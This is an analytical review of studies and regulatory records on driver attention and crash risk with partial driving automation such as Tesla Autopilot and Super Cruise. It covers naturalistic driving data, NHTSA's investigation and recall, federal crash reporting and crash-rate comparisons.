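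The details of the borrowers' events are more informative than the rates. In nine of the 12 near-crashes with both systems on, the driver braked hard for the vehicle ahead. In the other three, another vehicle merged or drifted into the lane. This fits the cut-ins that dominated the owners' events and the borrowers' most frequent complaint about cruise control, that it braked late and hard for slowed traffic. None of the 71 events involved a request to take over the steering, which is not surprising because most of these conflicts required braking.

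It is harder to say how many of these drivers were distracted. Russell and colleagues mention evidence of distraction in only one of the 12 near-crashes. Dunn and colleagues recorded a secondary task in 17 of the 24 events with one or both systems on, so at least six of the 13 events with both on must have included one. The counts presumably differ because the coders were judging different things. A driver talking to a passenger, for example, is doing a secondary task but may not appear distracted from the road.

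### Secondary tasks and glances in ordinary driving

The owners were doing a secondary task in 58% of the samples with both systems on, compared with 47% of the matched samples in which the same driver had both available but off. The odds of a secondary task were 54% higher with both on (odds ratio 1.54, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.30). The odds of a task that needed the eyes or hands, such as texting or adjusting the heating, were 81% higher (odds ratio 1.81, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.74).

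The rise from 47% to 58% of samples is an increase of about a quarter, which is smaller than the change in odds suggests. Purely mental tasks, such as talking to a passenger or on a hands-free phone, did not become significantly more common. The owners' behaviour changed when the car handled speed and steering together, but neither cruise control alone nor steering assistance alone made a significant difference.

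They also looked away for longer. In an average 10-second sample, their eyes were off the road for 1.3 seconds with both systems off and 2.0 seconds with both on. The share of off-road glances longer than 2 seconds rose from 0.2% to 4.4%. Dunn and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues, which found that crash and near-crash risk doubled when drivers looked away for more than 2 seconds in total. That study predates partial automation. Systems that keep the car in its lane and maintain its distance from the vehicle ahead may make a 2-second glance less dangerous, but they could also encourage drivers to look away for longer.

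The borrowers appeared to do the opposite, with a secondary task in 60% of samples with both systems on and 69% with neither. But most of the difference was in mental tasks, such as conversation, so it is more accurate to say that the borrowers talked less with assistance on than that they were less distracted. Tasks that needed the eyes or hands were about equally common, although the borrowers spent slightly less time looking at phones, passengers and other things unrelated to driving when both systems were on (0.8 seconds out of 15, compared with 1.2). After Russell and colleagues adjusted for road type, traffic and weather, the relation between assistance and secondary tasks was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051).

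Speeding also changed in opposite directions for owners and borrowers. With both systems on, owners exceeded the limit by at least 10 mph in 11% of samples, down from 17.5%, while borrowers did so in 19%, up from 16%. Dunn and colleagues suggest that some borrowers expected cruise control to slow the car when the speed limit changed. If so, these borrowers were speeding because they misunderstood the system, even though they may have been watching the road.

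The owners' samples also provide the baseline that Kim and colleagues lacked. Drivers were doing a secondary task in 46% to 58% of the uneventful samples, depending on which systems were on. Kim and colleagues found secondary tasks in 51% of their events with assistance on, and Dunn and colleagues found them in 31%. By either count, secondary tasks were no more common before a near-crash than at other times.

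This comparison is rough because the researchers did not choose the samples to represent all driving, and the coding windows may have differed. It also treats singing and texting alike. Phone tasks appeared in six of the owners' 45 events with assistance on, but a fair test of whether phones contributed would require comparing that share with phone use in ordinary driving.

### The novelty phase and other explanations

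Dunn and colleagues propose three phases of use to explain the difference between owners and borrowers. In the novelty phase, drivers test the systems in traffic to learn what they do, and do not yet fully trust them. In the second phase, drivers understand roughly how the systems behave and may begin to rely on them too much. In the third, experienced drivers rely on the systems routinely and may become bored, drowsy or inattentive as a result. Under this explanation, the borrowers spent all four weeks in the novelty phase, while most of the owners had moved past it.

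There is some evidence that new users test the systems. Russell and colleagues describe drivers of borrowed cars who kept their hands off the wheel to see how long the car would wait before warning them, often while explaining the system to a passenger. They did this in light traffic and clear weather while watching the road. But this was rare, and the researchers give details of only six cases in which the driver failed to react or take the wheel in time.

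Other findings fit the account less well. The borrowers already trusted the systems at the start of the loan. They rated their trust in both cruise control and steering assistance at about 5.6 on average on a seven-point scale, and it rose only slightly. At the end, they generally agreed that the steering assistance worked well enough for them to do something else. The relation between assistance and secondary tasks did not change significantly from week to week.

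Dunn and colleagues also looked at five drivers who had owned their cars for less than three months when they joined the study. These five accounted for a quarter of the events, but they drove so much that their event rate was no higher than average. When the researchers left them out, the odds of a visual or manual task with both systems on were about twice the odds with both off, up from 1.8 times. The change is in the direction the account predicts, but it is small, and removing almost any five people might shift the estimate as much.

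The groups differed in several other ways, any of which could matter:

- **Training.** The borrowers received about 90 minutes of instruction, including a test drive, while the owners received none from the researchers. People who have just heard about the limits of a system may watch it more closely.
- **Ownership.** A borrower may take more care with someone else's expensive car, and the owners had chosen the technology themselves.
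- **Cars.** Teslas made up 12 of the owners' 30 cars but only two of the ten loan cars. Among the owners' Teslas, which centred the car in its lane, 9.3% of glances at things unrelated to driving lasted longer than 2 seconds with both systems on, compared with 6.7% for all the owners' cars.
- **Roads and sampling.** The researchers did not match the borrowers' samples as they had the owners', but took one from every period of use above 40 mph. Some of the difference in the borrowers' behaviour may therefore come from the roads on which they left assistance off.

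Because the two groups differ in all these respects, we can't tell which difference mattered. Following the same drivers over time is a better test of the effect of experience, since their training, cars and ownership stay the same while their experience grows.

### Following new users week by week

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, followed 29 people who each borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 in the Boston area for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering and requires the driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel. The data came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) programme that records driving in cars with new technology. Coders noted phone use and other visual or manual tasks, such as eating and grooming, on limited-access roads. The researchers then compared the first two weeks with the last two.

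Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table gives each group's total time with Pilot Assist in the usable footage, and the share of driving time in which its drivers did a visual or manual task.

| Group | Weeks 1–2: hours with Pilot Assist | Time on tasks: Pilot Assist / manual | Weeks 3–4: hours with Pilot Assist | Time on tasks: Pilot Assist / manual |
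|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6 | 5.7% / 12.1% | 1.0 | 18.8% / 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4 | 7.4% / 12.8% | 0.6 | 24.7% / 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0 | 31.8% / 15.2% | 7.9 | 33.7% / 18.7% |

Groups A and B seem to have had a novelty phase. They did fewer tasks with Pilot Assist than in manual driving during the first two weeks, and more during the next two. Group C did about twice as many with Pilot Assist as in manual driving from the beginning, so if these drivers had a novelty phase, it was very short.

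The pattern in groups A and B is much less convincing given how little Pilot Assist use the table shows. In the second fortnight, group B's ten drivers used it for about 36 minutes in total. They spent 24.7% of that time, or about nine minutes, on tasks, and one or two long meals could account for all of it. Group A's drivers averaged about ten minutes each with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and six in the second. It is hard to see how anyone could develop overreliance from so little use, although the researchers excluded poor-quality footage, so the drivers may have had more practice than the table shows.

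Phone use did not follow a consistent pattern either. In group A, the share of Pilot Assist time spent handling a phone rose from 1.3% to 6.3%, and the share spent driving hands-free rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. Reagan and colleagues first reported this group's change in behaviour in 2021, and it attracted attention because handling a phone is known to increase crash risk in manual driving. Among the later drivers, phone handling fell to zero in group B and stayed below 1% in group C. Group C drove hands-free more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but for at most 2% of the time.

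Group C provides the best evidence that partial automation increases secondary tasks, because these drivers used it for 26 hours, but the difference from manual driving was statistically significant only in the first two weeks (odds ratio 2.25, confidence interval 1.10 to 4.58). The first software update had kept the steering assistance active on more stretches of road, and the second had made the warnings to hold the wheel more prominent. The group's training also emphasized the benefits of the systems more, while the earlier groups heard more about their limits. The researchers cannot separate the effects of these changes from ordinary differences between a group of nine people and a group of ten.

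Hours of experience do not explain the results across studies. The drivers who borrowed cars in Russell and colleagues' study averaged nearly ten hours each with both systems on, far more than any of the Volvo groups, but showed no clear increase in secondary tasks. If there is a novelty phase, neither elapsed time nor hours of use predicts when it ends.

Reagan and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Morando and colleagues that Tesla owners looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on, and that they drove hands-free much more than the Volvo drivers did. However, Dunn and colleagues cite preliminary results, also from the MIT programme, that Fridman and colleagues published in 2019. When Autopilot met a tricky situation, drivers either took over in advance or responded immediately. The two findings are compatible, since people may look away on an empty road and look back when traffic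 builds up. But Fridman and colleagues studied situations that ended with the driver taking over, so their results leave out any hazards the driver never noticed.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how new users respond to Autopilot's reminders to hold the wheel. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, nearly all of which ended at the first, silent stage. If a driver did not respond, the car added sounds and eventually locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

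By the fourth week, first-stage alerts had risen by 26% per mile, from one every 3.8 miles to one every 3 miles, but alerts that escalated had fallen by 64%. The drivers had apparently learned how long they could ignore the wheel before the alerts escalated. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel had risen by 33 percentage points since the first week, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving had risen by 9 points. They also let go of the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

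Mueller and colleagues write that drivers learned to respond faster, but this depends on the measure. First-stage alerts became about 0.4 seconds shorter, while drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on it in both the first and last weeks. The clearest change is that drivers triggered the first alert more often and let fewer alerts escalate. It is unclear whether this makes driving safer, because drivers had fewer long lapses but more short ones. The coders examined behaviour only around alerts, so the results do not show how attentive drivers were for the rest of the trip, and there was no manual driving for comparison.

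The longest of these studies of new users found less cause for concern. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, lent 30 people one of five car models for six to eight weeks. All were new to partial automation and commuted regularly on an interstate highway. The researchers told them to drive without the automation one day a week, so that the study also had data on each person driving manually in the same car on much the same route.

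The drivers used partial automation for over 70% of their time on the interstate, but tended to drive manually when conditions were demanding. They showed no significant increase in signs of fatigue or in fidgeting, which can indicate a wandering mind. According to Cooper and colleagues, patterns of texting, listening to the radio and other secondary tasks also contradicted the usual assumption that automation leads to dangerous distraction. However, warnings from the car became more frequent over the weeks, as in the Tesla study. Reagan and colleagues report that McDonnell and colleagues, working on the same project, found mental workload to be higher with automation than in manual driving after six weeks of practice. Drivers who had stopped supervising the car would be expected to have a lower workload with automation.

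The weekly manual day improves on earlier designs but does not remove the effect of drivers' choices. On the other days, drivers chose when to switch automation on and avoided using it on difficult stretches, but on the manual day they had to drive those stretches too. Drivers probably do fewer secondary tasks in heavy traffic, so this difference should make automation appear to increase distraction more than it does. A finding of little increase is therefore more persuasive than if the bias ran the other way.

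### When the system hands back control

Partial automation sometimes switches itself off and, unlike in a silent failure, warns the driver to steer. The MIT programme recorded such moments in detail for 14 drivers, who each had a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise for a month between April 2018 and May 2019. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on mapped highways and uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road.

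Super Cruise handed back control 265 times in 5,514 miles of use, or about once every 21 miles. Of these disengagements, 75% happened in daylight, 91% on dry roads, and only about 3% in construction zones or tunnels. A driver could not have avoided most of them by keeping to good weather and simple roads. In nine out of ten cases, the system stopped steering but left cruise control on.

The researchers analysed 187 of the disengagements in detail. Before the request, the drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time. Most had a hand on the wheel within about 1.5 seconds. Those who had been driving hands-free took 2.4 seconds on average to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those already holding the wheel. Lane centering kept working until the driver steered, so the car did not drift uncontrolled in the meantime.

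Drivers took longer to look back at the road. After the request, the share of glances at the road fell from about 80% to 69%, while the share at the instrument panel rose from 6% to 24%, presumably because drivers wanted to know what had happened and which systems were still on. Their eyes began to return to the road only after about 6 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels nearly 600 feet. An attentive driver can therefore look away from traffic for part of that time to interpret the display, which is a problem of design rather than misuse.

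The borrowers in Russell and colleagues' study also responded quickly. Of 449 requests to take the wheel, 118 came while the driver had both hands off it. In 95 of these, the driver reacted within 5 seconds, taking 0.94 seconds on average. The other 331 came while the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Many borrowers found the requests confusing or annoying.

Quick responses to alerts are only partly reassuring. Dunn and colleagues measured an average response time of 0.15 seconds to forward collision warnings in the owners' Teslas. People normally take longer than that to react to a sound or a light, so many of these drivers must already have been responding to the traffic. The average also excludes anyone who showed no visible response, and it cannot include hazards that the system didn't detect.

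### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement over attention comes from differences in the manual driving used for comparison. The comparison for owners is between drives by the same person at similar times and speeds. The comparison for borrowers covers a wider mixture of roads, while Reagan and colleagues compare all driving on limited-access roads above 25 mph, in light or heavy traffic. These comparisons therefore address slightly different questions about when drivers take on other tasks.

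The studies also measure different behaviours. Partial automation seems to affect whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel more consistently than where they look. Hands-free driving increased in two of the three Volvo groups and in the Teslas, but phone use rose clearly in only one Volvo group. Researchers who count having both hands off the wheel as disengagement will find more of it than those who count phone use, even in the same footage.

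Drivers decide when to switch assistance on, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Dunn and colleagues point out that some drivers may turn on both systems because they already intend to look at a phone. If so, the assistance did not cause the distraction and may even have made it less dangerous. Other drivers may pick up the phone only because the systems seem to be working well. Either behavior would produce the owners' results, and matching the samples by time and speed cannot distinguish the two because it does not account for drivers' intentions.

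Even a proven increase in distraction would not show that assistance leads to more events. The owners looked away more with both systems on, but had no clear increase in events. The car may have compensated for their inattention by keeping its lane and distance, or the owners may have chosen to look away when little was happening. Reagan and colleagues note that drivers tend to take up other tasks when they see no immediate threat, but that the longer they look away, the more likely they are to miss a threat as it develops.

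These studies are also far too small for event counts to settle the question. Russell and colleagues recorded 31 events in about 163,000 miles of driving above 40 mph or with assistance on. If assistance raised the event rate by 25% and drivers used it for half their miles, a study would need about 640 events to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of significance. At the same event rate, that would take more than 3 million miles of highway driving, about 20 times as much as the 120 borrowers did. A study of crashes alone would need far more miles.

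## Crash reports and crash rates

The naturalistic studies recorded too few crashes to analyse. Thousands of crash reports exist, but they rarely include the miles driven or a sample of uneventful driving for comparison. Much of the detail comes from an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, conducted between August 2021 and April 2024.

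### Sixteen crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA opened the investigation after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles attending to earlier collisions. By June 2022 it had examined 16 of these crashes, including a few into road maintenance trucks, all on controlled-access highways. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), forward collision warning activated immediately before impact in most of them, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph covers more than 750 feet.

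NHTSA had more detailed data for 11 of the crashes. In all 11, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, but none of the drivers took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Only two had received an alert about their attention in the last five minutes, and four had received none during their final period of Autopilot use.

Most of these drivers were therefore doing what the car required, and a coding scheme that looked for hands off the wheel would have found no misuse. Either they were not watching the road, or they saw the emergency vehicles and expected the car to stop. The logs do not show which. The term "silent failure" also fits these crashes poorly, because a warning usually sounded. In Kim and colleagues' table, a crash with a warning just before impact would fall among the events in which the system acted or warned, even if the warning came too late to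 help.

NHTSA also looked for the primary factor in a wider set of 191 crashes. It removed 85 because of external factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or because it had too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver failed to intervene when needed or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, the driver was using the system in conditions where the owner's manual warns of limitations, such as away from limited-access highways or in rain, snow or ice. Choosing one primary factor per crash hides combinations of factors. For example, when a driver fails to brake for a parked fire engine, the car has usually failed to brake in time too.

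### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

Before closing the investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported through August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes three types of crash that account for 467 of them. NHTSA set aside the other 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The full breakdown is in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

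| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Share of 467 | Share of 956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision with something in the car's path | 211 | 13 | 45% | 22% |
| Loss of control on a low-traction road | 145 | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Crash after inadvertent steering override | 111 | 0 | 24% | 12% |
| *Set aside:* another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 | – | 17% |
| *Set aside:* indeterminate | 131 | 4 | – | 14% |
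| *Set aside:* unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 | – | 8% |
| *Set aside:* Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 1 | – | 8% |
| *Set aside:* other | 37 | 0 | – | 4% |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is more ambitious than Autopilot but also requires the driver to supervise. NHTSA separately counted crashes involving the system's test version, the Beta, presumably because the investigation was about Autopilot.

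Frontal collisions make up 45% of the 467 crashes in the three main categories but only 22% of all 956 reviewed. The 467 leave out 165 crashes that another vehicle caused while Autopilot was working, and the 956 include crashes in which Autopilot was not fully on, so neither percentage is quite the share of crashes with Autopilot on. Adding the 165 to the 467 gives 632 crashes, of which 33% were frontal collisions. That is probably the best of the three estimates of how often a crash with Autopilot on was a frontal collision, although the 131 indeterminate cases could raise or lower it.

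The mix of crash types also changed during the review. NHTSA analysed 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in depth, using video, event recorders and data logs. For another 510 from the following year, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for only some. Among the crashes in the three main categories, frontal collisions fell from 57% in the first batch to 31% in the second, while losses of control on slippery roads rose from 21% to 43%. The 45% is therefore an average of two quite different samples. NHTSA writes that the second batch supported similar conclusions, but does not explain the shift. Autopilot may have improved at detecting obstacles, or the earlier reports may have over-represented the kinds of crash that attract attention.

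In the low-traction crashes, the car lost grip while steering assistance was on and generally left its lane almost at once. NHTSA describes this as use outside Tesla's recommendations, which makes it misuse by the manual's standard. But drivers could switch the system on in those conditions, and the published analysis does not show whether these drivers were watching the road. It also does not compare these crashes with skids during manual driving in the rain.

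In the override crashes, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the steering assistance, apparently without realising it, while cruise control stayed on. The car then held its speed but no longer kept to its lane. Of the 55 in the first batch, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override. The competing systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane centering while the driver steered and then resumed it, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched its steering off. NHTSA attributes these crashes to driver disengagement coupled with this design. They show disengagement and design combining more clearly than anything in the Virginia data, since an attentive driver would probably have noticed the drift and a different design might have prevented it.

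### How long drivers had to react

For the frontal collisions, NHTSA estimated how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It had enough data for 109 of the 143 in the first batch:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

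In 59 of the 109 (54%), the driver had at least 5 seconds. NHTSA also used event recorders and logs to examine drivers' responses in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered less than a second before the crash or not at all. Between 60% and 78% of the drivers therefore neither braked nor steered until the last second, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

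This is strong evidence that many of these drivers were not supervising the car. But it partly follows from how the category is defined, since NHTSA's summary limits it to crashes in which an attentive driver had adequate time to avoid or mitigate the collision. The sample also leaves out drivers who saw a stopped truck and braked, so the 54% does not show how often Autopilot users miss a visible hazard. A hazard can also be visible for some time before a driver can tell that it is stationary, although this would hardly explain 10 seconds of inaction.

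Neither the driver nor the system prevented these crashes. In a fatal crash in July 2023, for example, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time. The road had cross traffic, so the crash may have involved using the system on an unsuitable road as well as a failure to detect the truck.

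NHTSA's overall explanation was that Autopilot monitored drivers weakly but let them use it almost anywhere, a combination that made Tesla an outlier among the carmakers it examined. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", because drivers might infer that they aren't in control. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. In NHTSA's view, a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect in the car, especially if the maker could have foreseen the misuse, so the agency could blame both the driver's conduct and the car's design for the same crash. ISO 21448 has a similar concept of foreseeable misuse.

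### The recall and the inquiry into it

On December 12, 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot. Tesla accepted in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. According to the filing, as quoted by Teslarati, the changes depended on the car's hardware and included more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch the steering assistance on and off, and extra checks when drivers used it away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to the steering assistance.

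NHTSA closed the investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened an inquiry the same day into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the three main types in cars that already had the update. It also notes that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA wanted to know why the recall did not include other updates Tesla had released that seemed to address the same concerns. In a letter to Tesla quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), NHTSA reported that its tests with the car's camera obscured found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

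The 20 crashes do not by themselves show that the remedy failed. Crashes of these types averaged about 18 a month in the second batch of the earlier review, so 20 in roughly four months after the recall might suggest an improvement. But NHTSA listed only the crashes it had identified, which may not have been all of them, and not all the cars received the update on the first day.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers now pay more attention. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the inquiry has reached a conclusion.

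### The federal reporting order

The second batch of crashes came from reports that carmakers have had to file since 2021 under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes on public roads in which partial automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A crash still counts if Autopilot disengages in the last second. As with Russell and colleagues' window, the reports can also include crashes to which the system did not contribute. An unsuccessful attempt to switch the system on in that window also counts as engagement.

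The crash must also have at least one of these outcomes:

- someone dies;
- someone goes to hospital for treatment;
- an airbag deploys in any of the vehicles involved;
- a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user.

The order does not cover crashes in cars that have only adaptive cruise control. It also does not cover near-crashes, so nearly all the events in the Virginia studies would be missing from this database.

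The reporting rules have changed several times, which makes it harder to compare years. The original order required carmakers to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it, and it included crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, according to NHTSA's announcement. An amendment in force from May 2023 introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged", according to the lawyers Walters and Watkins (2023). Since June 2025, carmakers have had five days to report any reportable crash with partial automation, and such a crash is no longer reportable solely because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports criticised that last change and argued that NHTSA should strengthen the programme.

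In its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA rejected a proposal to drop partial automation systems from the order, because reports on these systems had informed numerous investigations. The agency is keeping the current rules and plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

### Why Tesla files most of the reports

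Tesla filed 2,439 crash reports on partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. The next two carmakers filed 99 and 60, and the other 17 filed no more than 31 each. These counts come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on two fatal Ford crashes. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers.

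Much of the disparity comes from differences in telematics, the data that a car sends to its maker over the mobile network. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes this way. Ford's telematics did not transmit airbag deployments, and Ford learned of one of the two fatal crashes from an online forum and of the other when the NTSB contacted it. Because a carmaker cannot report a crash it doesn't know about, the NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes involving partial automation.

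The NTSB's percentages allow a rough estimate of how much telematics affects Tesla's share of the reports. Without the reports that came through telematics, Tesla has about 415 of the remaining 750, or 55%. This overcorrects, because Tesla would have heard about some of the removed crashes from owners, the police or the press. If Tesla had used the same reporting methods as its competitors, its share would probably have been between 55% and 85%.

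Even 55% is a large share for one company, but it does not establish a higher risk, because drivers may use Autopilot for more miles than they use other systems. More than half of 2023 models from nine other large carmakers had lane centering, but that is weak evidence of how much drivers use it. The order does not require carmakers to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them, and NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted the counts for either. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, argues that the reports alone cannot show whether these systems are safer or more dangerous than conventional driving.

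However, NHTSA did not think that telematics fully explained the difference between Tesla and its competitors. It based its finding of a defect on the circumstances of individual crashes, including how long the hazard was visible, rather than on the number of reports. Tesla's reports are also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla received data mostly for crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. Tesla may also receive no data if the car has no mobile signal or the crash destroys its antenna.

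The numbers have continued to rise. In July 2026 Tesla reported 236 crashes, its highest monthly total, up from 135 in March, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, an article for the electric vehicle site Electrek. Electrek's tally for the first half of 2026 was 826, up 73% from the same period in 2025, as 快科技's *一个月撞207起创纪录！特斯拉自动驾驶事故超2021年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of the site's figures, reports. The criteria had become narrower in between, so a looser reporting rule cannot explain the rise. More cars and more miles on Full Self-Driving could, and without the mileage nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the risk per mile went up or down. (Electrek's totals for earlier years also run higher than the NTSB's, so the two series should not be joined.)

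The reports reveal little about causes. Carmakers can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating where its maker intended, and the written account of the crash. Tesla withholds the account in 99.9% of its reports, by Electrek's count, while Ford, General Motors, Honda and Toyota withhold very little. Tesla has argued that publication would harm it financially.

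Lambert matched four fatal crashes from July 2026 to police and press accounts. In one, a Tesla carrying a rideshare passenger turned left across the path of a motorcycle in Maryland, and three people died. The federal record shows a left turn at 20 mph with driver assistance engaged, but not which system was on, whether the driver had taken over, or where the driver was looking. NHTSA's review of a few hundred crashes with video and logs is more useful than a database of several thousand such records for judging how much system limits and driver distraction contribute.

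### Tesla's crash rates per mile

Tesla publishes crash rates per mile and presents Autopilot as a safety benefit. Its figures show fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than in Teslas with only the collision avoidance systems active. This comparison has the same flaw as the raw mileage shares in Russell and colleagues' study, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, notes that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. Those figures put the crash rate per mile on interstates at about a third of the rate on all other roads. A system that had no effect on safety, but was used only on interstates, would therefore appear to prevent about two-thirds of crashes when compared with driving elsewhere.

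According to Cicchino, Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. Even on the same highway, drivers may drive manually on the more demanding stretches, as they did in Cooper and colleagues' study. This makes the automation look safer than it is.

Crash rates also depend on the definition of a crash. Tesla usually counts only crashes in which an airbag, seat-belt pretensioner or similar device fired. This is reasonable when comparing one group of Teslas with another. But an airbag deploys in only 18% of crashes in police records, so the definition alone would make Teslas look more than five times safer if their rate were compared with a national rate based on all police reports.

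Critics also object that nobody has independently audited the mileage, according to 快科技's summary of Electrek's reporting. An audit would help, but a fair comparison would also need the miles broken down by road type, and preferably by weather and traffic.

### Whether equipped cars crash less

Researchers can avoid relying on Tesla's mileage by comparing cars with partial automation to otherwise similar cars without it. Cicchino did this for 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs, using police-reported crashes from 17 states and mileage estimates based on odometer readings. She looked at rear-end collisions in which the car struck another vehicle and at unintended lane departures, the crashes that the technology should be best at preventing. Both types were on limited-access highways, the roads it was designed for.

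She compared cars with partial automation to cars that had only collision avoidance. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking alone cut the Rogue's rear-end crash rate on highways by 49%, so partial automation had to lower it further to show a benefit. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that cars with partial automation had fewer crashes per mile than cars with only the relevant collision avoidance system. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

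| Crash type | Limited-access highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The Nissan results show an apparent benefit of about 25% on highways, but an even larger one on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have used the system. This suggests that something else about the cars or their owners was responsible. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because the difference in lane departures on highways was greater in the dark than in daylight. People who pay for optional technology may also drive differently. Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and that it is better regarded as a convenience.

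The slow-road comparison is clever but not decisive. Cicchino had estimates of total mileage, without a breakdown by type of road. If Rogue owners with partial automation did more of their driving on highways, she would have underestimated the benefit of partial automation on highways and made these owners look too safe on slow roads. This could account for some of the pattern. But to explain the whole rear-end difference on slow roads, the share of their driving done on those roads would have to be 43% lower than for other owners of the same model, which seems unlikely.

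A bigger problem is that Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not how often drivers used it. In an earlier study that she cites, Volvo drivers had partial automation on for an average of 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used theirs for 20% of their highway miles, a system that prevented every relevant crash while it was on would reduce the total number of those crashes by only 20%. The observed 25% reduction is therefore hard to attribute to the system, unless Rogue owners used it much more.

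The same arithmetic applies to the BMW result. At 20% use, a system that halved the risk while on would produce a ratio of about 0.9, and one that raised the risk by half would produce 1.1, both well within the interval. The study is a good reason to doubt claims of a large benefit across the fleet, but it can't exclude a substantial benefit or harm while the system is on. The cars are also old designs, and Nissan and BMW have since replaced these systems.

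Insurance claims lead to a similar conclusion. In 2021 studies that Cicchino summarises, the Highway Loss Data Institute examined claims for damage that drivers caused to other people's property. For the Rogue, collision warning and emergency braking reduced these claims by 8%, and neither adaptive cruise control nor partial automation reduced them further. For BMWs, warning and braking reduced claims by 13%, or by 25% when combined with adaptive cruise control, but adding lane centering made no difference.

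Either cruise control or emergency braking could have produced the 25% improvement. Cicchino found that BMWs with cruise control also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds. The claims also covered every kind of road, including car parks, which would dilute any effect on highways.

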